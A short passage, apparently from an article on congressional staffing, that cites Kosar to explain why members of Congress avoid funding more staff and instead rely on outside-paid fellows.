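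Congress could afford either option, since its budget is a tiny part of federal spending. Kosar attributes its reluctance to politics. Voters tend to assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more. Members can take on outside fellows without making that argument, because someone else pays the fellows.
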